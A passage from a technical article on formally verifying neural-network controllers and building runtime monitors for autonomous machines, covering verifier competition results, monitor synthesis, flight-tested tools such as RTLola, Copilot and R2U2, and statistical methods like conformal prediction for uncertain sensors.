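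A verifier is a program and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked incorrect. Incorrect answers include false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples, so their total doesn't show how many proofs were false. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer was on a set of questions designed to contain hidden counterexamples.

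False proofs can also go unnoticed, because the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs and looks for the most extreme outputs. As its developer acknowledges, this cannot prove anything. It still received full marks for 59 "proofs" about an aircraft taxiing controller. Other tools confirmed those answers, but the scoring did not require confirmation.

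Rounding is another source of error, because many verification methods assume exact numbers but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring each tool to produce a checkable proof. A small trusted program could then check it, as in KeYmaera X.

### Analysing the network and the physics together

A proof about the ACAS Xu networks alone does not establish that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how they move after each advisory and what the network advises next. Closed-loop verification analyses the network and the physics together. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, bounds the commands the network could give in those states, uses the equations of motion to bound the states one cycle later, and repeats.

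*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 problems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car about 80 to 100 m behind another, and the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, or 50 control cycles, the network must keep its car at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds behind the other. All four tools proved that it does. The three that modelled the separate control cycles took between 0.5 and 3.2 seconds.

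This proof shows that the network keeps its distance without a backup controller, but only for five seconds and for starting speeds within a range of 0.2 m/s. By contrast, the cart's proof covers runs of any length that start anywhere in the safe set.

The same approach can handle a quadcopter with 12 state variables, which is far too many for the grid method in the previous section. It works because it follows only the states reachable from a limited starting set. One tool proved in 33 seconds that a neural network controller brings the quadcopter to the right height and keeps it there. Another took 58 minutes, and a third could not prove it even though simulations suggested the controller was correct.

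Closed-loop analysis can also show when a network's advice is inadequate. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. In the test, an aircraft is descending towards another about 130 feet below it and must keep more than 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the accelerations the advisory permits, the requirement holds for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second but fails at 25.5 and 28.5. If the pilot always chooses the worst permitted acceleration, it holds only at 19.5, the slowest of the four rates.

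Scaling up is hard mainly because the overestimates accumulate from cycle to cycle, like the growing boxes in the previous section. Sasaki and colleagues report that none of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. A spacecraft docking problem has simple equations of motion, but no tool solved it because its speed limit depends nonlinearly on the distance.

The way a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. For a robot that must drive around an obstacle, one tool took 412 seconds to verify a normally trained controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points.

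### Regions that nobody can define

No formula separates images of pedestrians from all other grids of pixels, so verifiers cannot prove that a camera network recognises a pedestrian in every image of one. They work instead with regions that are easy to describe, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by a small amount in each pixel, which excludes images of the same pedestrian in a different coat.

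Several sets of questions in the 2026 competition are meant to relate more closely to what images depict. One covers the images a camera would record if it moved slightly, but only by tiny amounts, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another adds a second network that generates pictures of a car at a given distance, so that a proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the chosen limits. Whether real photographs resemble those pictures has to be tested separately.

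In a similar method for text, researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, used a language model to convert each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checked whether a small classifier gave the right answer throughout the box. It settled all 1,080 checks and found counterexamples in 662. A counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. Any proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers.

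Large language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. Zheng and colleagues recommend proving properties of smaller components and interfaces around such models instead. Specification may be a harder problem than size. Proving that a model never gives harmful advice would require a precise definition of "harmful advice", even with unlimited computing power.

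### Combining these proofs with a runtime monitor

A proof about the network and a runtime monitor cover different failures. If the cart's network provably brakes at gaps of 5 to 6.6 m and speeds of 5.9 to 6 m/s, the mechanism will not need to override it in that range. The proof does not apply at 5 m/s, but the mechanism's gap rule still does. The proof also gives no protection if the distance sensor is wrong or the brakes are weak, but separate monitors can check both.

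The monitor can also check the proof's assumptions. In the cruise-control example, the proof assumes that the car in front brakes at a particular rate and that the starting speeds fall within a narrow range. The monitor can compare both with actual readings and report when the proof no longer applies. The VerticalCAS results could similarly provide an operating limit on the descent rate.

Verifiers can also check a neural network inside the monitor, such as a learned barrier function. The network is usually small, and the region to check is the whole range of states in which the system operates, so it doesn't have to be defined by what the inputs mean. The 2026 competition included 12 such functions, for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six valid and finding counterexamples for the other six.

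## Building the monitor

For the cart's safe-set invariant, the monitor is a single comparison that an engineer can write by hand. Monitors for rules about order and deadlines are harder to write correctly because they have to store the right information about past events. Engineers therefore often generate these monitors from the formula, which is called monitor synthesis.

### From a formula to an automaton

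A synthesis tool can turn an LTL formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as readings arrive. Take the rule that the cart must stand still until the operator gives clearance, in the weaker form that lets it wait forever. The automaton has three states, each with its own verdict:

| Current state | Next state if still, no clearance | Next state if moving, no clearance | Next state if clearance given |
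|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (inconclusive) | Waiting | Violated | Satisfied |
| Violated (false) | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Satisfied (true) | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The monitor starts in "waiting" and stays there while the cart stands still. If the fourth reading shows the cart moving without clearance, the monitor switches to "violated", and no later reading can change that. The monitor processes each reading with one look-up in the table and stores only its current state, however long the run lasts.

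Bauer and colleagues find the verdicts by building one automaton for the formula, which identifies the bad prefixes, and another for its negation, which identifies the good ones. The stronger version of the clearance rule produces exactly the same table, because after any finite wait the required clearance might still come. In the worst case, the table grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, but the engineer finds out its size before deployment.

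### Computing robustness as readings arrive

A monitor that reports robustness has to store numbers as well. If an "always" covers the whole run, the monitor needs only the lowest margin so far. If it covers a limited window, the lowest margin eventually drops out, and the monitor then needs the lowest margin still in the window.

Suppose an engineer checks the brakes with the rule that deceleration must stay at or above 3 m/s² throughout any 0.4 s of full braking, a window of three readings. The monitor could search the whole window at each new reading, which is trivial for three readings. But a sensor with 1,000 readings per second and a one-minute window would need about 60,000 comparisons per reading.

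*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) adapts a faster method from signal processing. The monitor keeps a list of only the margins that could still become the minimum. When a new reading arrives, it deletes any margin that has left the window, then any margin at least as high as the new one, and adds the new one at the end. The margins deleted in the second step can no longer determine the minimum, because the new one is no higher and will stay in the window longer. The first entry in the list is always the minimum.

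| Time (s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Margin | List after this reading | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | window not yet full |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | window not yet full |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each margin enters the list once and leaves it at most once, so the average work per reading does not depend on the length of the window. But if the margins rise for a whole minute and then fall sharply, the fast sensor's monitor has to delete about 60,000 entries after a single reading. It also needs enough memory for a full window. An engineer whose monitor must always finish on time has to plan for this worst case.

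Computing time is not a problem for the cart. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, tested a library of STL monitors on a desktop computer, and the slowest version took about 0.5 milliseconds per reading. That is 0.25% of the cart's 0.2-second cycle, although a small on-board processor would be slower.

### Why future windows delay the verdict

For an "eventually" rule such as "brake within 0.4 s of a warning", the monitor can report success as soon as the brakes come on, but it can report a violation only after the 0.4 s have passed. For an "always" rule, it can report a violation immediately but must wait until the window ends to confirm success. Long "eventually" windows are therefore more dangerous. With a 5 s braking deadline, the cart could travel 30 m at 6 m/s before the alarm.

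Monitoring tools often rewrite such formulas in terms of the past. The braking rule becomes "if there was a warning 0.4 s ago, the brakes have come on since". This simplifies the program but doesn't shorten the delay. When operators are nested, their time windows add up. Yamaguchi and colleagues monitored a simulated Toyota service robot with the rule that, at every moment in the next 7 s, its perception error becomes small within 5 s. Confirming this rule takes 12 s of data.

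The researchers also gave each part of the robot's software its own rule. When they deliberately broke the path planner, the robot hit a desk, and the planner's monitor reported a violation before the collision monitor did. Monitoring individual components can therefore give an earlier warning and help engineers locate a fault.

A monitor can report a range of possible robustness values while it waits for the remaining readings. After the first two brake readings in the table, the robustness of the full window can be at most 0.6, whatever the third reading is. An alarm that has to trigger the brakes is better designed without future windows. The safe-set invariant avoids them by including the stopping distance in a condition on the present state.

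### RTLola, Copilot and R2U2

Three tools that engineers have used on aircraft or spacecraft differ in the rules they accept and the code they produce.

| | RTLola | Copilot | R2U2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules it accepts | Calculations on streams of data, with real-time windows | Calculations on streams, and several temporal logics | Temporal logic with finite time limits, signal processing and probability models |
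| What runs on the vehicle | A program or a configured chip | C code | A program or a configured chip |
| Memory and timing | Analysis before deployment gives the memory needed; the chip version also has predictable timing | Fixed memory; no loops or recursion | Finite time limits bound the history it needs |
| Trials | DLR research aircraft, Volocopter cargo drone | NASA drones | Small satellite, humanoid robot, NASA simulations |

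An RTLola specification defines streams of values. Input streams carry sensor readings, output streams compute new values from them, and triggers raise alarms. RTLola can compute averages, which STL has no operator for. For example, an engineer can raise an alarm if an aircraft's current height differs too much from its average over two minutes.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, built monitors for an unmanned helicopter at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. They put the monitors on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The monitor for each of the three specifications needed less than 600 bytes of memory and drew no more than 2.1 watts, about a third of the peak power of a Raspberry Pi 4 hobby computer. When they replayed the log of an earlier flight, the geofence monitor detected all 12 of the helicopter's crossings.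 Schirmer reports that a geofence monitor on an FPGA has since flown.

A later project used RTLola at the aircraft maker Volocopter. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues describe a test flight in *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), in which a monitor in the ground station of a cargo drone that can carry 200 kg reported to the remote pilot. They found that the specification stayed stable during development while the data formats and connections around it kept changing. They therefore put a translation layer between the monitor and each environment, from log files to the real aircraft, so that engineers didn't have to change and revalidate the monitor itself.

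Copilot, developed with NASA, produces C code that engineers can build into existing flight software. Scott, Perez and colleagues explain how it keeps memory use constant in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026). For example, a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures stores them in a five-element array, and each new value overwrites the oldest. Copilot rejects any specification that depends on future values or needs an unlimited history.

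Engineers can start from the FRETish sentences described earlier. According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), a tool called Ogma translates them into Copilot, which generates the C code. Some rules change with each mission, however, and *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (2020) notes that new monitors for each flight mean installing new software on the aircraft. It suggests standard monitors with values that the operator fills in before take-off.

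Galois, a company that works on Copilot, reports that early flights on a NASA drone used the tool to detect failures of the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. NASA's Langley Research Center also uses it to monitor drone test flights, according to the project's January 2025 release announcement. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification*, by Goodloe, Perez and Scott, reports that Copilot's developers adopted NASA's software standards and can now certify the generated monitors as safety-critical flight software.

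R2U2 is meant for systems with little spare computing power. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier installed it on the on-board computer of CySat-I, a small satellite built at Iowa State University. About a quarter of such satellites fail. Another team fitted R2U2 into unused space on the chip that controls the knee of NASA's humanoid robot Robonaut 2.

R2U2 can also check plans on the ground. Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues (2026) use it to check simulated runs of the task schedules for NASA's Lunar Gateway space station. A realistic schedule produces thousands of verdicts per run, so they also built tools that trace each failure to the task that caused it.

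### The NASA runway study

A NASA study also uses R2U2 to monitor an unmanned aircraft that steers itself along a runway (He and Schumann, 2024, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*). The study took place entirely in a flight simulator. A camera on the right wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

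There is no equation for when such a network will fail, so He and Schumann obtained many of the monitor's limits from a statistical model. Their tool, SYSAI, simulates a run down the runway under chosen conditions, such as a starting position or a patch of dirt on the lens. It uses the result to update the statistical model, which predicts the outcome under conditions SYSAI has not tried. Each run takes about three minutes, so SYSAI picks the next one where the result should improve the model most, usually near the boundary between success and failure.

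For example, the model predicts how far the aircraft will stray from the centreline given its starting position and heading. He and Schumann set a limit of 40 feet (12 m) and used a simple shape, such as an ellipse, to approximate the set of starts predicted to stay within it. R2U2 then only has to check whether the actual start lies inside that shape.

The full monitor has 28 requirements and reads its signals once a second. They include:

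- An aircraft near the right edge of the runway must not point further right for more than 10 s.
- The network's estimates must neither freeze nor jump around.
- The camera image must be bright and sharp enough.
- The system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

The last rule came from a weakness that SYSAI found. The network had been trained only on images from 9 a.m. It worked well in the morning and even better around noon, but after 2 p.m. the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway and the system effectively stopped working. The rule still allows operation for half an hour after performance starts to drop.

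SYSAI also compared two networks. One performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor therefore switches to the second network when dirt appears in those places. If neither network is suitable, a conventional fallback system takes over.

The study shows how testing can supply limits for a monitor when theory cannot. It gives weaker evidence that the monitor works, because He and Schumann do not report how often the monitor caught a failure or raised a false alarm. The limits also come from tests with simulated shadows and dirt, which may affect the network differently from real ones.

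The runway-edge rule has a more basic problem, because it uses the network's own estimate of the aircraft's position. If the network places the aircraft on the centreline while it is drifting off the runway, the monitor reports no violation. The navigation system provides an independent starting position and speed, but the monitor has no independent measurement of the distance from the centreline during the run.

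### Independence from the AI

The cart's monitor would have the same weakness if it used the neural network's camera-based estimate of the gap. A separate distance sensor removes that weakness. The monitor should also keep working when the AI's computer fails, which a second sensor alone does not ensure.

Schirmer describes a flight test that achieved only part of this independence. A six-rotor drone used a neural network to detect people, represented by mannequins, near a landing site. A lidar also scanned the scene, and conventional software looked for objects in its data. The monitor, written in RTLola, accepted a detection only if the lidar had recently shown an object in the same place. In the flight, it confirmed correct detections and rejected a false one.

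The network and the monitor had separate sensors but ran on the same on-board computer, so one computer crash could have disabled both. The monitor also checked only the network's detections, so it could not catch a person the network had missed. For a landing drone, that error is more dangerous than a false detection. To catch it, the monitor would also have to check whether the network's output accounted for each object the lidar found.

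Schirmer explains the trade-off in where to run a monitor. A monitor on the same computer as the AI has access to internal data such as processor load, receives data quickly and shares a clock with the rest of the system. If the monitor runs on separate hardware, a failure of either computer does not bring down the other, but the monitor has access to less data and engineers have to synchronise it. The helicopter monitor at DLR ran on its own chip and received its data from the existing flight recorder, so it took no processor time or memory from the flight controller.

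Independence also matters when someone may tamper with a signal. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, and an attacker can fake these messages. Baumeister and colleagues monitored a Volocopter function that avoids other aircraft. An aviation standard requires a second sensor to check the broadcasts this function uses.

### Missing readings and wrong clocks

A monitor can miss a violation because its data has stopped arriving. Suppose the cart's distance sensor fails when the gap is 8 m, and that value stays in memory. The monitor will keep comparing 8 m with the required distance five times a second and find no violation, even when the cart hits the obstacle. Code from Copilot can fail in this way because the main program has to update the inputs before it calls the monitor.

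One remedy is to number the readings. Baumeister and colleagues used a rule that each message number must be one higher than the last. If the cart's distance sensor numbers its readings, the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the number stops rising.

A monitor must run on its own schedule to detect that readings have stopped, because a rule that runs only when a reading arrives will not run once they stop. RTLola can evaluate rules at fixed times, and the DLR helicopter's monitor checked every second whether the GPS unit had sent at least ten updates in the last three seconds. However, that monitor could send an alarm only when it next received data from the aircraft, so the alarm would not have got through if all the data had stopped at once.

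Clock errors can change the length of a deadline. Copilot counts steps, and the engineer decides how long a step lasts. If a rule allows the cart two steps to brake and an overloaded computer runs the monitor every 0.4 s instead of every 0.2 s, the deadline doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 s. R2U2 similarly requires readings at equal intervals. The Gateway simulations produce events at irregular times, so the R2U2 team wrote a conversion program and proved it correct.

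Sensors that report at different rates are also hard to combine. The Volocopter drone's monitor needed several sensors to decide which phase of flight the drone was in, but they never reported at the same moment. Baumeister and colleagues had the monitor calculate how often each condition had been true over the last second, instead of combining single readings.

### Proving that the code matches the specification

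A correct specification doesn't help if Copilot translates it into faulty code. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which checks each monitor after Copilot generates it. It tries to prove that the specification and the C code raise the same alarms with the same values at every step, for every possible input. It also proves that the code either cannot crash or crashes only where the specification does.

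The proof uses induction, like the cart's safety proof. CopilotVerifier shows that the values in the specification match those in the C program's memory at the start. It then shows that if they match at one step, the specification and the program raise the same alarms and the values still match at the next step. SMT solvers complete most of the proof automatically, so an engineer usually doesn't have to add anything by hand.

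While developing CopilotVerifier, the team found several bugs in Copilot, all since fixed. Some could have made a monitor access memory incorrectly. Another affected the function that returns the sign of a number. For zero, the specification gave 0 but the C code gave 1. If the cart's loading rule had used this function to check that the speed was zero, the monitor would have raised an alarm whenever somebody loaded a stationary cart.

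Scott and colleagues completed the project in just under a year by building on existing tools, whereas proving a whole compiler correct has usually taken teams several years. But their proof covers only an intermediate form of the program, so engineers still have to trust the final translation into machine code. The chain of proofs by Bohrer and colleagues, described earlier, did extend to machine code.

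A proof about the code also cannot show that the specification is sensible. Schirmer added a partial check for this to Lola, the language from which RTLola developed. In one example, a monitor can order an aircraft to brake during take-off, release a parachute in flight or abandon a landing. The engineer states that no two of these may happen at once, and an SMT solver checks whether the specification guarantees this.

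The guarantee in this example depends on the assumption that the aircraft only lands inside its geofence. A landing outside it could trigger both the parachute and the order to climb away. Schirmer therefore also has the monitor check such assumptions in flight. The monitor checks the guarantees directly only when an assumption fails, which saves computing time.

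## Monitoring with uncertain sensors and predictions

A monitor with flawless code can still give the wrong verdict if its inputs are wrong. The cart's monitor only has an estimate of the true gap to the obstacle. This estimate may come from a laser sensor or from a neural network that analyses camera images.

### Adding a margin for a known error

Suppose the sensor's maker guarantees that every reading is within 0.3 m of the true gap. At 6 m/s the cart needs a gap of 6.86 m before the mechanism can pass on any command, but when the sensor reads 6.86 m, the true gap could be as small as 6.56 m. The simplest fix is to add the error to the required gap, so the mechanism brakes whenever the sensor reads less than 7.16 m. Any reading that meets the new requirement guarantees a true gap that meets the old one, so the safety proof still holds.

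The engineer must use the gap rule to convert a speed error into extra distance. If the true speed may be 0.2 m/s above a reading of 6 m/s, the engineer calculates the gap for 6.2 m/s, which adds another 0.37 m.

In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) prove that the error in a formula's robustness never exceeds the largest error in the margins it combines, however long the formula is. This is because "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" each select one of the margins rather than adding them. For example, if every margin is accurate to 0.3 m, the robustness of an hour-long run is also accurate to 0.3 m.

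All this depends on the guaranteed limit on error. Nobody can guarantee such a limit for a neural network that estimates distance from images, because an unusual image may produce an error of any size.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the guaranteed limit with one based on past errors. It gives a value that the next error will stay below with a chosen probability, and it needs no knowledge of how the network works. Kapoor and colleagues used it to set the thresholds for their reference images. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to predicted robustness. Their monitor observes a run up to some moment, has a neural network predict the rest, and calculates the robustness of the whole. For the cart, the procedure would be:

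1. Record 99 calibration runs and keep them out of the network's training.
2. Stop each run at the same moment, say two seconds after the start, and calculate the predicted robustness.
3. Subtract the robustness that the run really had in the end. A positive result means that the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Sort the 99 results and take the 95th smallest. Suppose it is 0.5 m.
5. In a new run, subtract 0.5 m from the predicted robustness. If the prediction is 0.8 m, the true robustness is at least 0.3 m with a probability of at least 95%.

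If the new run is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95% chance of taking one of the lowest 95 places, which would make it no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. For *K* calibration runs and a permitted failure probability of *δ*, the engineer uses the calibration error at rank (*K* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up, as the bound.

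The method needs at least 19 runs to set a limit with a permitted failure rate of 5%. With 18 runs, the limit would be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which does not exist. For the one-in-a-billion failure rates of commercial aviation, the method would need about a billion runs.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and allowed an error rate of 5%. The prediction error stayed within the limit in 96 of 100 new runs, and every run that the monitor passed as safe met the requirement. In a driving simulator, they had only 200 calibration runs for each of two lane-keeping controllers. The prediction error stayed within the limit in 95 of 100 runs for each controller, but the monitor passed one run in which the car later strayed too far from the centre of its lane.

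A second version of the method limits the error of every predicted state, then computes the worst robustness those limits allow. The engineer can then see which part of the formula is at risk and when. But this version has to divide the 5% among all the predicted steps. The F-16 test had 200 steps, which left 0.025% for each and raised the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 3,999.

### What the 95% covers

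The guarantee is an average over runs, so the limit can hold less often under some conditions than others. Suppose one cart run in ten takes place at night, and the error stays within 0.5 m in every daytime run but in only half of the night runs. The overall rate is still 95%. Lindemann and colleagues point out that the probability also averages over the choice of calibration runs, so an unlucky set of 99 can produce a limit that holds in fewer than 95% of runs.

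The 5% is also a share of all runs, not of the runs that the monitor passes as safe. If the monitor passes only one run in ten, half of those could break the requirement without the overall share exceeding 5%. Similarly, in tests by Hoxha and colleagues, one comparison monitor with a 90% guarantee certified only 0.1% of the moments as safe for a difficult driving requirement, and about a quarter of those verdicts were wrong.

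The guarantee also applies only to a single check at a moment fixed in advance. The cart's monitor checks five times a second, so the probability that at least one of its limits fails during a run can be far higher than 5%.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The counting argument fails if the new run is not of the same kind as the others, but engineers can allow for the change if they know how large it can be. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) measures the change by total variation distance, among other things. This distance is the largest difference in the probability of any one event between the old and new conditions. If it is at most 2%, the engineer with 99 runs takes the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. If it reaches 5%, no finite limit remains, because situations that never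 occurred in calibration could make up the whole 5% of runs in which the error may exceed the limit.

Small changes can matter. In one example, raising the standard deviation of the random noise in an F-16's altitude from 3 feet to 3.5 feet produced a distance of about 14%. The limit was supposed to hold in 80% of runs. When it was applied directly to the robustness, the ordinary method missed that target and the corrected one reached it.

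The size of the change still has to be estimated. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a small amount of data from where the system will be used, then reweights the calibration runs to match. If 10% of the calibration runs took place in rain but 30% of the new ones will, each rainy run counts three times as much as before. This helps only if the calibration runs include some rain and the estimate is good.

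Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the limit during operation and needs no estimate. The monitor compares each prediction with what happened, then widens the limit after a miss or narrows it slightly after a success. In the standard version with a 5% target miss rate, a miss moves the setting that controls the limit 19 times as far as a success does, so the adjustments balance when one prediction in twenty misses.

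*Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025) describes a robot that uses this method to predict pedestrians' paths and rules out actions that would be unsafe given the uncertainty. It had higher safety rates than the comparison methods and kept further from people. Its journeys took about as long in two of the test settings and longer in the third, which had dense crowds. The adaptive guarantee applies to the long-run share of misses, so it gives little assurance about the first minutes after a sudden change.

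### Betting against a safety certificate

Conformal prediction assesses a forecast, but an engineer may instead want to know whether a safety certificate is still valid, especially a barrier certificate that a neural network learned from samples. In the stochastic form described earlier, the certificate is a function *B* of the state, which here must not rise on average. A learned *B* may violate this condition in states that the samples missed, and a valid *B* may become invalid when the machine changes.

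Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, have the monitor bet that *B* will rise. The monitor starts each run with an imaginary stake of 1. Before each step it chooses a number *λ*, using only what has happened so far, and after the step it multiplies the stake by

1 + *λ* × (change in *B*)

If *λ* is 4, the factor is 1.2 when *B* rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and 0.8 when *B* falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The monitor keeps *λ* at or below 1/*B*, which is 5 when *B* is 0.20, so the stake cannot become negative.

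If the certificate is valid, *B* does not rise on average and no betting strategy can expect a profit. By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so an alarm at 20 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% per run, even though the monitor checks after every step. If the certificate is invalid and *B* keeps rising, the stake grows exponentially. With a factor of 1.2 at every step, it passes 20 after 17 steps.

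At 6 m/s, the cart travels about 20 m in the 3.4 seconds that 17 steps take. The audit is therefore too slow to replace the gap rule. It is better suited to gradual changes, or to machines that take many small steps.

The choice of *λ* makes a large difference. Cao and colleagues bet more when *B* has recently been rising steadily and nothing when it has been falling. They compared this with always betting the maximum, which amounts to tracking how far *B* has risen above its starting value. Each test used 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs from each and a false-alarm limit of 5%.

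| Certificate | Result with adaptive bets | Result with maximum bets |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, first system | False alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state | At most 4.8% |
| Valid, second system | No alarms | No alarms |
| Made invalid by a disturbance during the run | Alarm rate above 5% for 82% of starting states | For 18% |
| Badly learned from the start | Alarm rate above 5% for 79% of starting states | For 24% |

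An alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict danger. In the disturbed system, a stricter version of the adaptive monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none of them left the safe region. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, and the mathematics does not limit how often the monitor misses a real failure.

The largest test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It controlled a simulated arm in three tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The researchers injected six faults, for example by rotating the arm's commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When alarms triggered a protective stop, the arm left the workspace in 19. There were no alarms in 30 runs without faults. Evaluating the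 certificate and updating the stake took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, less than 1% of the arm's 50-millisecond cycle.

This result depended on a more sensitive setting than the one in the table. Cao and colleagues set the basic false-alarm level at 10% and made early alarms easier by setting the threshold at a stake of about 4 at the beginning of a run and 10 at the end. That raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms to about 27%. With a constant threshold of 10, the arm would have left the workspace in 40 runs instead of 19.

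Most of the remaining failures happened quickly. In some runs the arm left the workspace within two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. Stopping the arm also leaves its task unfinished, and only 10 of the 180 faulty runs ended with the task complete. When the researchers used the recorded data to correct the arm's commands, the number of completed tasks rose to 101, and the arm left the workspace in only one run.

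The certificate used 134 exact values from the simulator, including the positions of all objects. A real arm would have to estimate many of these from images, so sensor error would again be a problem.

### Estimating a hidden state

Sometimes the danger depends on something no sensor measures directly. In a hidden Markov model, the system moves between hidden states with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. A monitor can use the observations to estimate the likely state, and then calculate the risk of a violation within a set number of steps.

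Suppose the cart's track is wet on 10% of days. A moisture sensor reports "wet" on 90% of wet days and 10% of dry days. After a "wet" report, the probability that the track is wet is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. If the track is wet on 20% of days, the probability after the same report is 69%.

An engineer with few records may know only that between 10% and 20% of days are wet. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) handles this by storing a range for each probability of moving between states. The monitor reports the highest risk possible within those ranges, which in this example is based on 69%. The ranges start almost as wide as possible and narrow as simulated runs are added. If the highest and lowest possible risks for a kind of run still differ too much, the method gathers more runs of that kind.

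They tested the monitors on problems such as an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway. They compared the results with those of an ideal monitor, which knows the true probabilities but sees only the same observations. On one problem with two robots, a model with a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the model with ranges almost never did. Two methods that learned to predict risk directly from observations, without a model of the states, were much less accurate.

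Using ranges takes more computing. On another version of the robot problem, an estimate took 20 milliseconds with ranges and 1.8 without, though both times fit easily within the cart's cycle. A more serious limit is that the engineer has to supply the list of states and the possible moves between them. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the variables in a simplified game of snakes and ladders, the risk estimates were sometimes too low even with ranges. On the largest runway problems, with more than 10,000 states, no method performed nearly as well as the ideal monitor.

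### Monitoring from images when the rules change

A delivery robot may have to keep 1 m from people on one mission and obey a speed limit on the next. A network trained to predict the robustness of one formula needs new training and calibration for each new rule. Hoxha and colleagues designed two image-based monitors that avoid this.

The rolling monitor uses a network to estimate seven current margins, such as the clearance in front and to the left, from recent images. It stores the estimates and uses them to evaluate any formula about the recent past. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates summaries of the past, namely the smallest and largest values of each margin over five windows of different lengths, 70 numbers in all. Evaluating any rule that joins these summaries with "and" and "or" then takes only simple arithmetic.

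Both monitors use conformal prediction to calculate how much to subtract from the estimated robustness. The table gives this allowance for the rule that the front margin has stayed positive throughout a window, with a 90% guarantee at one randomly chosen moment in a run.

| Window | Simulated crossroads, rolling | Simulated crossroads, semantic basis | Waymo driving data, rolling | Waymo driving data, semantic basis |
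|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 4 steps | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| 16 steps | 2.25 | 0.56 | 2.94 | 1.91 |

The rolling monitor's estimates are easier to learn, but its allowance has to cover the largest error in the window, so it grows quickly as the window gets longer. The semantic-basis monitor needs only one allowance, for the finished summary, but it supports fewer rules because someone has to choose the windows before training.

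A guarantee for every moment of a run requires a much larger allowance. At the crossroads, the semantic-basis monitor's allowance for the 16-step rule rises from 0.56 to 5.61. The share of moments it can certify as safe falls from 87% to 37%, although the robot was safe almost all the time. A mechanism that braked whenever it lacked a certificate would keep stopping this robot.

The Waymo test used real traffic, but instead of real camera images, the researchers used small overhead pictures they drew from the vehicles' recorded positions. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the monitors would perform with glare or a dirty lens.

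### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

All these statistical methods depend on past data, so it helps to know when an input is unlike that data, or "out of distribution". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, distinguishes two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, familiar things look different, such as a runway covered in snow. In a semantic shift, the image contains a kind of object absent from the training data.

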